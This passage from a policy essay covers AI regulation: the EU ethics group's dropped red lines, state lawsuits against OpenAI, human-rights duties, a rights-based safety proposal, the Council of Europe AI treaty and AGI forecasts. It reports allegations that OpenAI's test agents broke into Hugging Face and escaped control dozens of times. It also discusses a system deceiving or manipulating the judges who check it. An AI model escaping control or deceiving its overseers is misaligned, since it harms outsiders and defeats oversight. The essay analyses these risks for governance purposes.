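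The best-known accusation concerns the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a body of 52 people whom the European Commission asked in 2018 to write ethics guidelines. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, was one of its few ethicists. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* reports that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the fashion retailer Zalando, had to define "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. They held several workshops and drew up a list.

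The group's draft, published in December 2018, listed the uses that Metzinger wanted to rule out under the milder heading of "critical concerns". These included the scoring of citizens, AI systems that hide that they are not human, and lethal autonomous weapons. The draft also mentioned longer-term possibilities, such as artificial consciousness and an AGI that improves itself without supervision, and the group acknowledged that its members had not agreed on this part of the text.

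*Ethics washing made in Europe*, an April 2019 opinion piece by the philosopher Metzinger, described how the red lines had disappeared from the guidelines. The group's chairman, a former Nokia executive, asked whether the word "non-negotiable" could be removed. Industry representatives and others who wanted a positive vision then insisted on dropping the term "red lines" altogether. By this account, the group deleted three of the prohibitions and weakened the rest. Metzinger still thought the guidelines were the best in the world on the subject. His slides for a European Parliament event that March (Metzinger, 2019) had been blunter about industry's influence, calling the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated".

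The final guidelines, published on 8 April 2019, recommended regular assessment of longer-term concerns but moved AGI to a footnote, which added that many people thought such concerns unrealistic. Metzinger complained that the group had ignored long-term risks, which slightly overstates it. Haggstrom (2019), a Swedish mathematician who writes about existential risk, adds in his blog post *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that he and Metzinger prepared some passages near the end of the process, none of which survived. He also agreed with the charge that industry cultivates ethical debate to buy time.

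This account comes mainly from one disappointed participant, though AlgorithmWatch heard similar things from other members. The group never meant its guidelines to replace regulation. In June 2019 it published separate policy advice that called for a ban on mass scoring of people, a red line the ethics guidelines had lost, and the EU's AI Act later prohibited some forms of social scoring. The guidelines may have delayed the law, but it is hard to say by how much, because nobody knows when the Commission would have proposed an act without them. Legislators can also ignore ethicists whether or not a code exists. In 2020 two of the group's ethicists complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission's plans for AI policy had disregarded its own experts.

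People usually cite the dispute to show that present harms need law. That seems right, and Molavi (2019) drew this conclusion at the time, warning of "ethics shopping" and calling for enforced red lines. But the dispute counts at least as much against leaving long-term safety to professional ethics. A group with many industry members could not maintain a firm limit on citizen scoring, a practice everyone present could picture. It seems unlikely that a similar group would maintain one on AGI, because its members don't agree that there is a danger and no victim will come forward to object.

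### Does talk of AGI distract lawmakers?

Others see the distraction coming from the opposite direction. On their view, fear of AGI is what keeps legislators from protecting people now.

In *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), the Brussels think tank CEPS criticises longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to the interests of future generations. According to CEPS, longtermists would rather discuss a hypothetical extinction than regulate the AI that public administrations, hospitals and employers use today. CEPS also argues that they overlook other serious threats that AI might help to reduce, such as climate change and pandemics, and that they treat survival as the only goal when people also want education, work and healthy ecosystems.

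CEPS's main technical objection is about discounting. Policymakers normally count a future loss for less than the same loss today, partly because it may never happen, and CEPS says longtermists refuse to do this. If a loss *L* has probability *p* and would occur in *t* years, its weight today at a discount rate *r* is

*pL* / (1 + *r*)^*t*

At a discount rate of 3% a year, a loss a hundred years away counts for about 5% of the same loss today, so the objection is strong for remote dangers. A loss ten years away still counts for 74%. CEPS placed superintelligence in "the very far future". If it is nearer than that, a person can discount the future in the ordinary way and still worry about superintelligence, without being a longtermist.

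Under the same formula, a distant harm can outweigh a present one if it is severe enough. Suppose a disaster would kill 100 million people in ten years. If its probability is one in a thousand, its weight today is about 74,000 deaths, far more than most present harms from AI. If its probability is one in a million, its weight is about 74 deaths. Nobody can measure the probability well enough to choose between these figures, and CEPS and the people it criticises disagree more because of that uncertainty than because of the discount rate.

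*Charting the Geopolitics and European Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Csernatoni, 2024), asks who benefits from stories about extinction. It quotes a colleague's warning that hype about superintelligence could draw attention and resources away from more pressing risks and shape policy to suit powerful companies. Csernatoni wants more concrete evidence for the claim that AI threatens human existence. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, went further in a 2025 article on AGI and digital governance. Mueller considers AGI a confused idea and thinks society should govern particular uses of AI through the institutions that already deal with them, such as copyright law for training data and medical regulators for medical devices.

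Mueller's advice works well for uses that already have a regulator. It doesn't cover dangers from a general model that its developer is still testing, because no product has reached a regulator yet.

All these writers assume that attention to one danger takes attention away from another. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in three experiments, published in 2025. They showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. People worried more about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

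The experiments are large and the result is fairly clear, but they measured what members of the public felt shortly after reading a headline. A legislature's time is more limited than a reader's capacity for worry, because a parliamentary committee that spends a month on one bill cannot spend that month on another. Nobody seems to have run a comparable study of legislators, their staff or the groups that lobby them. In a 2023 essay, Erich Grunewald looked at recent policy, web searches and fundraising and found little sign that concern about extinction had set back work on current harms, though he has some stake in the answer because he writes from within the effective altruism movement.

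CEPS and Csernatoni both discuss the example of the European Union. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Three months later the EU's institutions agreed on the AI Act, most of which concerns present uses. CEPS was relieved that alarm about extinction had not swayed the regulators. This outcome is the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts. But the text was nearly finished by the time of the speech, so the outcome is weak evidence about what happens at the start of a legislative process, when priorities are still open.

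A company might also talk about distant dangers as a deliberate distraction, to avoid rules on the product it sells now. Lawfare's criticism of technology executives, mentioned earlier, makes this point. The sensible response is to regulate the product. It would be odd to excuse the company from duties concerning distant dangers as well, just because it raised those dangers in bad faith.

### The suits against OpenAI

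In the United States, state attorneys general, who enforce state law on behalf of the public, have done more than any other officials about present harms from chatbots. They are also addressing the risk of losing control of AI.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. Later that month, New York's attorney general subpoenaed the company on behalf of 42 states (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Texas sued the same month (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*) and California sued in November, bringing the number of states that have sued to at least eleven.

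Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe the allegations in the eight October suits. The states mainly claim that OpenAI told the public, and especially parents, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse the company of designing the chatbot to flatter users and make them dependent on it, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. They cite OpenAI's unkept voluntary pledge to devote more computing power to safety research as evidence that its show of safety was false.

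No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". In August it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, and Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the suits may date from before then. The states reply that the newer version may be no less dangerous, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of its protections did not work as intended. Party politics may also play a part. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) points out that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans. In 2023, 42 attorneys general had joined the litigation against Meta.

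These are present harms, and most of the four marks are clear. The rights at stake include life and children's privacy. Named private plaintiffs have sued separately. The states are seeking financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

OpenAI is likely to fight hardest over causation, because a person usually makes a decision between the chatbot's words and a death. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a private suit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. States can avoid some of this difficulty by using consumer protection law, because an attorney general who proves that a company deceived the public about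 safety generally does not have to prove that the deception caused a particular death.

None of this needed a new AI statute. EPIC, an American privacy group, commented on the Florida case that no law has an exemption for AI. Suing under existing law has also worked before. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over claims that its platforms had harmed young people, and it promised stronger protections for them. But the settlement came almost three years after the main group of states sued, when a child who was 13 at the start would have been about 16.

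The attorneys general treated loss of control as a present concern. In August, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, Iowa's attorney general led 15 states in demanding an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Iowa's October suit includes claims about children and a separate count on the testing of autonomous agents. Idaho's suit refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". A court is unlikely to find that threat proved, and the claim might make a judge take the rest of the complaint less seriously.

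California's suit is entirely about loss of control. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the break-in was foreseeable because OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in an environment with known flaws. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and by OpenAI's account, it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The state also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

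Nobody disputes that the break-in happened, but OpenAI's fault is in dispute, and the company holds most of the evidence. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The Dutch government similarly kept its risk model from the court, and the judges held the secrecy against it. They could do so because the European Convention on Human Rights requires a state to justify interfering with private life. In the OpenAI case, the defendant is a private company and California has to prove its case.

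The complaint's title page names two laws, one on unfair competition and one on public nuisance, and neither mentions AI. California is asking the court for an injunction as well as penalties. If it succeeds, a judge in San Francisco could set safety conditions for tests of unreleased models under public nuisance law, which people more often use against polluters and noisy neighbours.

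## Can human rights law reach dangers that lie years ahead?

European judges have derived duties of prevention from human rights, and since 2021 two courts have held on human rights grounds that governments must plan decades ahead for climate change. These rulings count against the view that rights law suits near dangers and professional ethics suits distant ones, although that view seems to have some support, since courts usually apply the right to life after somebody has died.

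### The duty to protect life

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids states from killing people unlawfully. The European Court of Human Rights has held that the article also requires states to protect people from threats from others. Lawyers call this kind of duty a positive obligation.

The leading case is *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998). A London schoolteacher became obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, and in 1988 he shot and wounded the boy and killed his father. The police had already known of several disturbing incidents. The Court held that a state breaches Article 2 if its authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified person and did not take reasonable steps within their powers. It added that the duty must not put an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities. The family lost on Article 2 because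 the Court found no decisive stage at which the police should have foreseen the shooting.

An AI system that nobody has built yet fails this test easily. The risk it poses isn't immediate, and it threatens nobody in particular.

States also have a duty to regulate dangerous activities, even when no particular victim can be identified. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people in the slum below. An expert report had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the Court held that a state must have laws and inspections that effectively deter threats to life from any dangerous activity, whether a public body or a private company runs it. The Court extended this protection slightly in January 2025, in *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy*. Criminals had dumped and burned waste around Naples for decades, and the Court did not require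 residents to prove that the pollution had caused a particular illness. Italy had known of the general danger for years, and scientific uncertainty about its exact effects did not excuse inaction.

This duty fits AI much better. A government that read expert warnings about a type of AI development but left it unregulated would be in a weak position in Strasbourg after a disaster. But in both cases the dangerous thing already existed, and people lived near it. The Court has never said that a state must regulate an activity because of what it might become in ten years.

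### Two climate rulings

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court dealt with a longer period in March 2021. A 2019 climate law required the country to cut its emissions to 55% below their 1990 level by 2030, but said little about the years after that. Several young people challenged the law. The court rejected their claim that the state had already failed in its duty to protect life and health, because legislators have a good deal of freedom in how they fulfil that duty. The young people won instead on an argument about liberty.

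The government's environmental advisers had estimated that Germany could emit about 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onward and still do its share to limit warming. The law would have let the country emit nearly all of this by 2030. Almost everything people do still causes some emissions, so the state would then have had to restrict their lives drastically. The court held that legislators may not put off such severe restrictions on freedom to later years, and gave them until the end of 2022 to set out how emissions would fall after 2030. Parliament changed the law within about three months and moved its climate neutrality target from 2050 to 2045.

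In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women argued that their government was doing too little about the warming that makes heatwaves deadlier. The Strasbourg court found a breach of Article 8, on private and family life, and did not decide whether Article 2 applied. It held that a state must set a date for carbon neutrality and a total for its remaining emissions or something equivalent, adopt intermediate targets, show that it is meeting them, and keep the targets up to date. The court gave states little freedom to decide whether to act but left them wide freedom to choose their methods. It rejected the individual complaints of four women because none could show that climate change affected her severely enough, so the case went ahead only because the association could sue. The Hague court had similarly let interest groups challenge SyRI.

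Both courts required a plan and left most of its contents to politicians. This approach would suit AI fairly well. Judges could decide whether a government has assessed the danger, appointed someone to watch for it and prepared for an emergency, but they are in no position to decide how capable a model should be allowed to be.

The German argument about liberty might also apply to AI. If a government lets a dangerous capability spread freely, it may later be able to contain it only by monitoring what people do with their computers. A mild duty on a few developers now could then protect more freedom than it takes away. But anyone making this argument in court would need an equivalent of the 6.7 billion tonnes in the German case, and AI has no agreed quantity that developers are using up. Even the two companies arguing over a common limit on training can't agree on how to measure it.

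The bigger difference is that scientists agree more about climate change than about the dangers of AI. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries governments approve line by line, calls human influence on warming unequivocal. Switzerland did not contest the basic science, and it had accepted international targets that judges could hold it to. About a hundred experts wrote the first International AI Safety Report in 2025 with the backing of some thirty governments. They reported that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The 19% chance of a catastrophe reported in surveys is an average of very different opinions, so it doesn't show a consensus.

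A court may not need experts to agree on how likely a danger is, if they agree that it is possible and would be irreversible. The German judges said that legislators must take account of reliable indications of serious or irreversible harm even while the causes remain uncertain. But they based this duty on a constitutional clause protecting the natural foundations of life, and applying that clause to software would be a stretch. A case against a government for failing to prepare for AGI would probably fail today. It might succeed if a scientific panel with the standing of the climate panel reached a clear finding, or if states first accepted targets in a treaty.

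### Giving AI systems a court to predict

*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2023), by the engineer Bajgar and the legal scholar Horenovsky, proposes one set of rights-based principles for both the law and the design of AI systems.

Bajgar and Horenovsky begin with negative rights, which are rights not to be harmed or interfered with, such as the rights to life, to property and to freedom from torture. A positive right, such as the right to education, entitles a person to receive something, usually from the state. Every AI system can be required not to kill anyone, but it would make no sense to require every cleaning robot to provide pensions. Negative rights are also easier to agree on. Most countries protect life and property in some form, though for different religious, ethical or political reasons, and Bajgar and Horenovsky think even authoritarian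 governments don't want machines violating rights in their streets. An AI system would pursue whatever goal its owner gave it, as long as it respected these rights as a minimum.

A list of rights is too vague for an engineer to use, so the next step is to name a body that rules on what they mean. Under this definition, a system's behaviour complies with human rights if that body would judge that it does. The body would ask which rights are relevant, whether the system interferes with them, and whether the interference is justified. Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest an international convention, national courts to enforce it against companies, and a specialised agency that draws on the experience of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

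The body could hear only a tiny share of cases, so AI systems would learn to predict its rulings and reject plans that it would probably condemn. Developers could train them on past judgments (the Strasbourg court alone has issued more than 60,000), statutes, human feedback and ordinary text. If a prediction was uncertain, the system would choose a safer plan, ask a person or do nothing.

Engineers can't tell a system to avoid all risk, since almost every action carries some. Instead, the system subtracts a penalty from its reward in proportion to the chance of a violation. Suppose the most it can earn from its task is *R*, and its designers want it to reject any plan whose chance of violating a certain right is *p* or more. The penalty for a violation should then be

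*P* = *R* / *p*

If *R* is 100 points and *p* is 1%, the penalty is 10,000 points. A plan with a 1% chance of a violation then has an expected penalty of 100 points, which cancels out the best possible reward. At lower risks, the penalty still discourages the plan but doesn't rule it out. The method works only if the reward has an upper limit. Otherwise, the system might always find a reward large enough to outweigh the penalty.

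For the last step, *Narrow Rules are not Enough* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), a shorter version of the argument by the same two authors, proposes that producers of autonomous systems have a legal duty to prevent violations of negative rights and be liable if they fail. If a user could cause a violation, a sufficiently powerful system should have a mechanism that blocks it. Where that isn't practical, the producer should explain the risk clearly enough for the user to take legal responsibility. More detailed rules would still cover most everyday cases, and the general duty would apply where they leave a gap.

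### A recommender that no narrow rule forbids

Bajgar and Horenovsky give an example of such a gap, in which a company sets a recommender system to maximize clicks. Because people who believe conspiracy theories click more predictably, the system plans to show users conspiracy videos until they believe them, and then to show them more. Each video and each recommendation may be legal. Rules against biased data or leaks of personal information wouldn't apply, because the harm comes from changing what people believe to make them easier to predict.

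Bajgar and Horenovsky described this plan to GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and asked whether it violated the spirit of human rights. Its answer was that the plan did, because it manipulated users and so violated their freedom of thought. They offer this as an illustration and say that models of the time could not do this reliably. A current model's answer would be more polished, but it is hard to know whether a court would agree, because judges have seldom had to decide when persuasion violates freedom of thought.

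In an example with invented numbers, this uncertainty determines what the system does. Suppose the conspiracy plan would score 90 out of a possible 100 points, an honest plan would score 60 with no risk to rights, and the penalty for a violation is 10,000 points.

| Predicted chance that the body finds a violation | Expected penalty | Conspiracy plan after penalty | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
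| 5% | 500 | −410 | Chooses the honest plan |
| 0.2% | 20 | 70 | Chooses the conspiracy plan |

A system that learned mainly from past cases might well predict the lower figure, because it would have found few judgments against anything similar. The general principle covers the new harm in theory, but the system avoids that harm only if it can predict how judges would apply the principle.

The European Union's AI Act has since added a narrower rule that might cover this recommender. It prohibits some manipulative systems that distort people's behaviour and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Legislators could write this rule because people had spent years studying recommenders and complaining about them. The case for a general duty is strongest before such a rule exists, and for harms so large that legislators shouldn't wait for one.

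### Where the proposal is weak

Human rights law mainly binds states, so nobody can sue OpenAI at the European Court of Human Rights. Bajgar and Horenovsky accept this but note that courts in some countries, mostly European ones, already apply constitutional rights between private parties. Their convention would extend the idea by having each state impose duties on companies through its own law. States also have positive obligations, so a state that fails to restrain a company can itself be in breach. Neither route is much use without the countries where the leading developers are based, and the United States and China are not parties to the European Convention on Human Rights.

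Prediction is also least reliable for the new kinds of cases that the proposal depends on. The defendants in past cases are mostly people, companies and governments, and a future AI system may do things that none of them could. Critics pointed out that early software for predicting Strasbourg judgments worked from texts the court had released together with its decisions, so it was hardly predicting anything. Much better models have appeared since then, but they can't make up for the lack of rulings on questions that no judge has decided.

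A system that does nothing whenever it is unsure may be safe in novel situations, but it will often be useless. A company whose product keeps stopping to ask for help has a commercial reason to make it less cautious. Someone outside the company would therefore have to test how cautious the product is, so the proposal would still depend on inspection and licensing.

A very capable system might also learn to predict the judges and use those predictions to find harmful plans they would approve by mistake, hide the evidence, or influence the judges themselves. Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest giving the judges AI assistants and letting them revise old rulings when stronger assistants become available, so that a system could not count on a deception lasting. They say manipulation of the judges remains a serious open problem. This problem matters a great deal for loss of control, where the fear is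 that a system will deceive the people checking it. The proposal is more convincing for systems that try to follow the rules and need to know what those rules are.

Liability has a different weakness, since a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected harm to society is $50 billion, but the expected loss to the company is only $500 million, because bankruptcy caps what it pays. If it cared only about money, it would spend no more than $500 million to remove the risk. If the catastrophe killed most people, there might also be no court left to hear the claim.

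This objection is right about compensation, but it doesn't rule out every use of liability. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, so that companies pay for the risk while they still can. Compulsory insurance would have a similar effect, if insurers were willing to sell it. Bajgar and Horenovsky would also let their agency rule on insufficient prevention before anyone is hurt, once it is clear what proper prevention involves. For a catastrophe, that power matters far more than damages.

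### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe has written a treaty that puts some of this into practice. The Council, which is separate from the European Union, is the organisation of 46 states behind the European Convention. The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first legally binding international treaty that aims to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

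The Council of Europe's (2024) convention requires states to apply its principles to public authorities and to private bodies acting on those authorities' behalf. For all other companies, each state may either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". According to the Dutch Treaty Database's record, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway chose to apply the principles to companies, the European Union will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures.

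States must assess and reduce risks to human rights, with stricter measures for more severe and more probable harms. Where appropriate, they must require testing before first use. They must consider potential effects as well as actual ones, so the treaty can cover dangers that don't yet exist. They must also give people an effective way to complain and have an independent body to oversee compliance.

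The treaty requires a state to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that the state itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but it doesn't require the state to impose one. The clause is about uses of AI, so it does not clearly cover a pause in developing more capable models.

Three exclusions further weaken the treaty for long-term safety. It does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company's most capable model usually falls under this last exclusion for months. The exception for testing might cover a case like the Hugging Face break-in, in which an unreleased system damaged outsiders, but a government could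 easily interpret the exception more narrowly. States must still exchange relevant information about risks that arise in research, which could be useful if companies told them about those risks.

The treaty has no court of its own. States settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means and report to a conference of the parties on what they have done. Bajgar and Horenovsky's whole proposal depends on a court, although the Strasbourg court can still hear complaints under the older convention.

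The treaty also has no legal force yet. It needs five ratifications, including three from member states of the Council of Europe. By 23 October 2026 it had 21 signatories, among them the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, but not China. Only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, and the Union doesn't count towards the three because it isn't a member state. Once the treaty has the ratifications it needs, it takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if four more signatories had ratified it on 24 October, it could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027, more than two years after it opened for signature.

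### International law without a new treaty

That record makes it harder to rely on treaties for dangers that may be close. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Beatrice Walton nevertheless argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026) that the warnings of technology company leaders make international legal efforts to regulate AI urgent. In 2016, Hagemann had taken the companies' attention to AGI as a reason for officials to stand back. Koh and Walton's inference seems better, since a company that warns of a danger it can't control alone is in effect asking for help, whatever its other motives.

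Lawyers could do some of this without a new treaty. An earlier article in Just Security argues that most international rules are general enough to cover new technology if lawyers interpret them in light of new circumstances. The International Court of Justice, for example, has held that the ban on the use of force applies to every kind of weapon. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the court also held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights. A government that knew an AI company's agents were breaking into foreign computers, and did nothing, might breach that rule.

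Koh has helped develop international norms this way before. During the COVID-19 pandemic, he and other experts formed the Oxford Process, which issued statements on how international law applies to cyber operations against hospitals, elections and infrastructure. More than a hundred leading specialists signed each one, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*. Koh said they took a "grassroots" approach because the groups already developing such norms "were all stalemated". A statement like this can appear within months, but it is soft law, and it becomes stronger if a court or government adopts its interpretation. The existing rules also mostly concern what one state does to another, which leaves out the harm a company might do to people in its own country.

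### Agreement without a shared theory

Rights may be politically useful even where courts are slow to act on them. People who worry about discrimination and people who worry about extinction often compete to be heard by the same officials. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge argued in 2019 that this division was a mistake and that the connections between near-term and long-term concerns deserved more attention. Bajgar and Horenovsky cite them to support building general legal structures before more advanced systems arrive.

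In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested that the two camps in AI policy could support the same measure for different reasons and leave their larger argument unsettled. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement". Judges often agree on how to decide a case while disagreeing about the theory behind it, and countries can sign a declaration of rights without agreeing on where rights come from. Bajgar and Horenovsky think human rights could be the basis for such an agreement in AI policy, because strong protection of rights would help against both kinds of danger.

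Civil rights groups and researchers worried about loss of control both have good reason to support a duty to report serious incidents. The groups would use the reports to find victims and bring cases, and the researchers would look in them for early warnings. Both also have reason to support protection for whistleblowers and access for outside testers. Iowa's suit against OpenAI, which combines claims about children with a count on autonomous agents, suggests that a public official can act on both concerns without a theory that unites them.

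This kind of agreement is weakest when a measure helps only one side. People concerned with welfare algorithms and hiring tools lose little if a treaty exempts unreleased models, because those systems cause harm when they are used. For people concerned with loss of control, the exemption may cover the most dangerous period. An alliance that avoided discussing its reasons could easily accept the exemption in negotiations without some of its members noticing what they had lost.

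## Is there time to make law before AGI arrives?

A country that dislikes the treaty's exemption for unreleased models can pass a stricter law of its own. Whether that law would come in time depends on how long legislators take and how soon AGI arrives. We can look up how long past laws took, but the arrival of AGI can only be forecast, and those forecasts have changed a lot in ten years and still differ by decades.

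### How the forecasts moved

When the White House wrote in 2016 that general AI was at least decades away, it had some survey evidence behind it. The extracts that MIRI reprinted mention a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. The White House report recommended repeating such surveys often enough to see opinion change, and running tournaments that reward accurate forecasts. Researchers have since done both. By autumn 2023, AI researchers' even-odds date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. (The 2040 and 2047 dates aren't comparable, because the later survey used a much more demanding definition.)

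Leading developers now expect AGI far sooner. On 25 November, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance that "Minimal AGI" will arrive before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* summarises an earlier interview in which Legg described Minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI, which he expects three to six years later, would cover the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg was already predicting in 2011 that AGI would arrive around 2028, so most of the change in forecasts has come from the rest of the field.

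Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has changed his estimate more recently. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that in October he expected AGI in two to three years, down from three to five earlier in the year, though news outlets disagree about the earlier figures. His definition of AGI is close to what Legg calls full AGI. Legg would expect full AGI between 2030 and 2033 if minimal AGI arrived in 2027, while Hassabis expects it in about 2028 or 2029.

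The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier in under three months. In August, its most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50% chance that before 2029 an AI company would rather rely on AIs alone for its research than on the best human researchers without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 10 November all the group's forecasters thought this would probably happen in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because AI was helping.

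Other informed people expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the forecasts of a panel questioned in April and May. The typical expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, gave a median date of 2047.

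Ege Erdil, another researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the median date for full automation at 2040. He and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about a feedback loop in a conversation Patel hosted in November (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). Kokotajlo thinks that once AI can do AI research, it will probably speed that research up enormously, even with a fixed supply of computing power. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years because the evidence is thin, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Both think serious planning is needed.

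### How well earlier forecasts did

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public greatly underestimated progress, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. A forecast that what the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

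Even Todd, who is more bullish about AI than most, underestimated its progress in mathematics. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September of that year. Researchers underestimated progress on open problems by even more. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand researchers, the median date for AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026.

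Older forecasts look more accurate. In one survey, 352 AI researchers predicted the dates of 32 milestones. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that they had got the overall pace "just right". Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close. They were almost exactly right on FrontierMath, for instance, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill.

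This probably happened because progress sped up after 2024 and most people expected it to return towards the old trend. Todd, who also made errors, explains them this way. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, and so has some stake in the verdict. The questions also had short deadlines, and nobody can score a forecast of AGI itself until AGI arrives. A model can improve faster than expected on every test and still lack something that ordinary jobs require. Most forecasters were right, for example, that AI would not yet have had large effects on economic output or employment.

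Still, the scoring counts especially against the slowest forecast, because Todd took several of the failed predictions from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In the spring survey, the panel's experts expected the best model at the end of 2026 to succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person about 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already published a result of just over three hours. I would therefore treat 2050 as too late for that definition of AGI, but an error of a few months on a software test can't show whether the right date is 2045 or 2030.

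### Definitions, methods and interests

Much of the disagreement is about what to call AGI. The institute's panel had to imagine a commercially available system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Legg's minimal version only has to match what most people can do. Cotra (2026) warns in *Six milestones for AI automation* that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years. A two-year forecast could become a six-year one without any new evidence, and six years would be enough time to pass most laws.

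The forecasting methods are also weak, as the people who use them admit. The AI Futures Project used to extrapolate the length of software tasks that AI can complete. But its forecasters don't know how long those tasks must become before a company could do without human programmers, or whether growth will keep accelerating. In August they added two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which made the group somewhat more confident. But the same few people had guessed the inputs for each, and they thought their existing views might have biased them. Three months later, METR's estimate of current progress put the speed-up at a level that even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance.

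Company leaders have reasons to talk about early dates for AGI, since investors and talented staff prefer a company that is about to build something extraordinary. Hassabis argues against writing rules before people understand the technology better and, in Kanchwala's account, says that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". If his AGI forecast is also right, legislators who waited even a year for better understanding would have only one or two years left to act.

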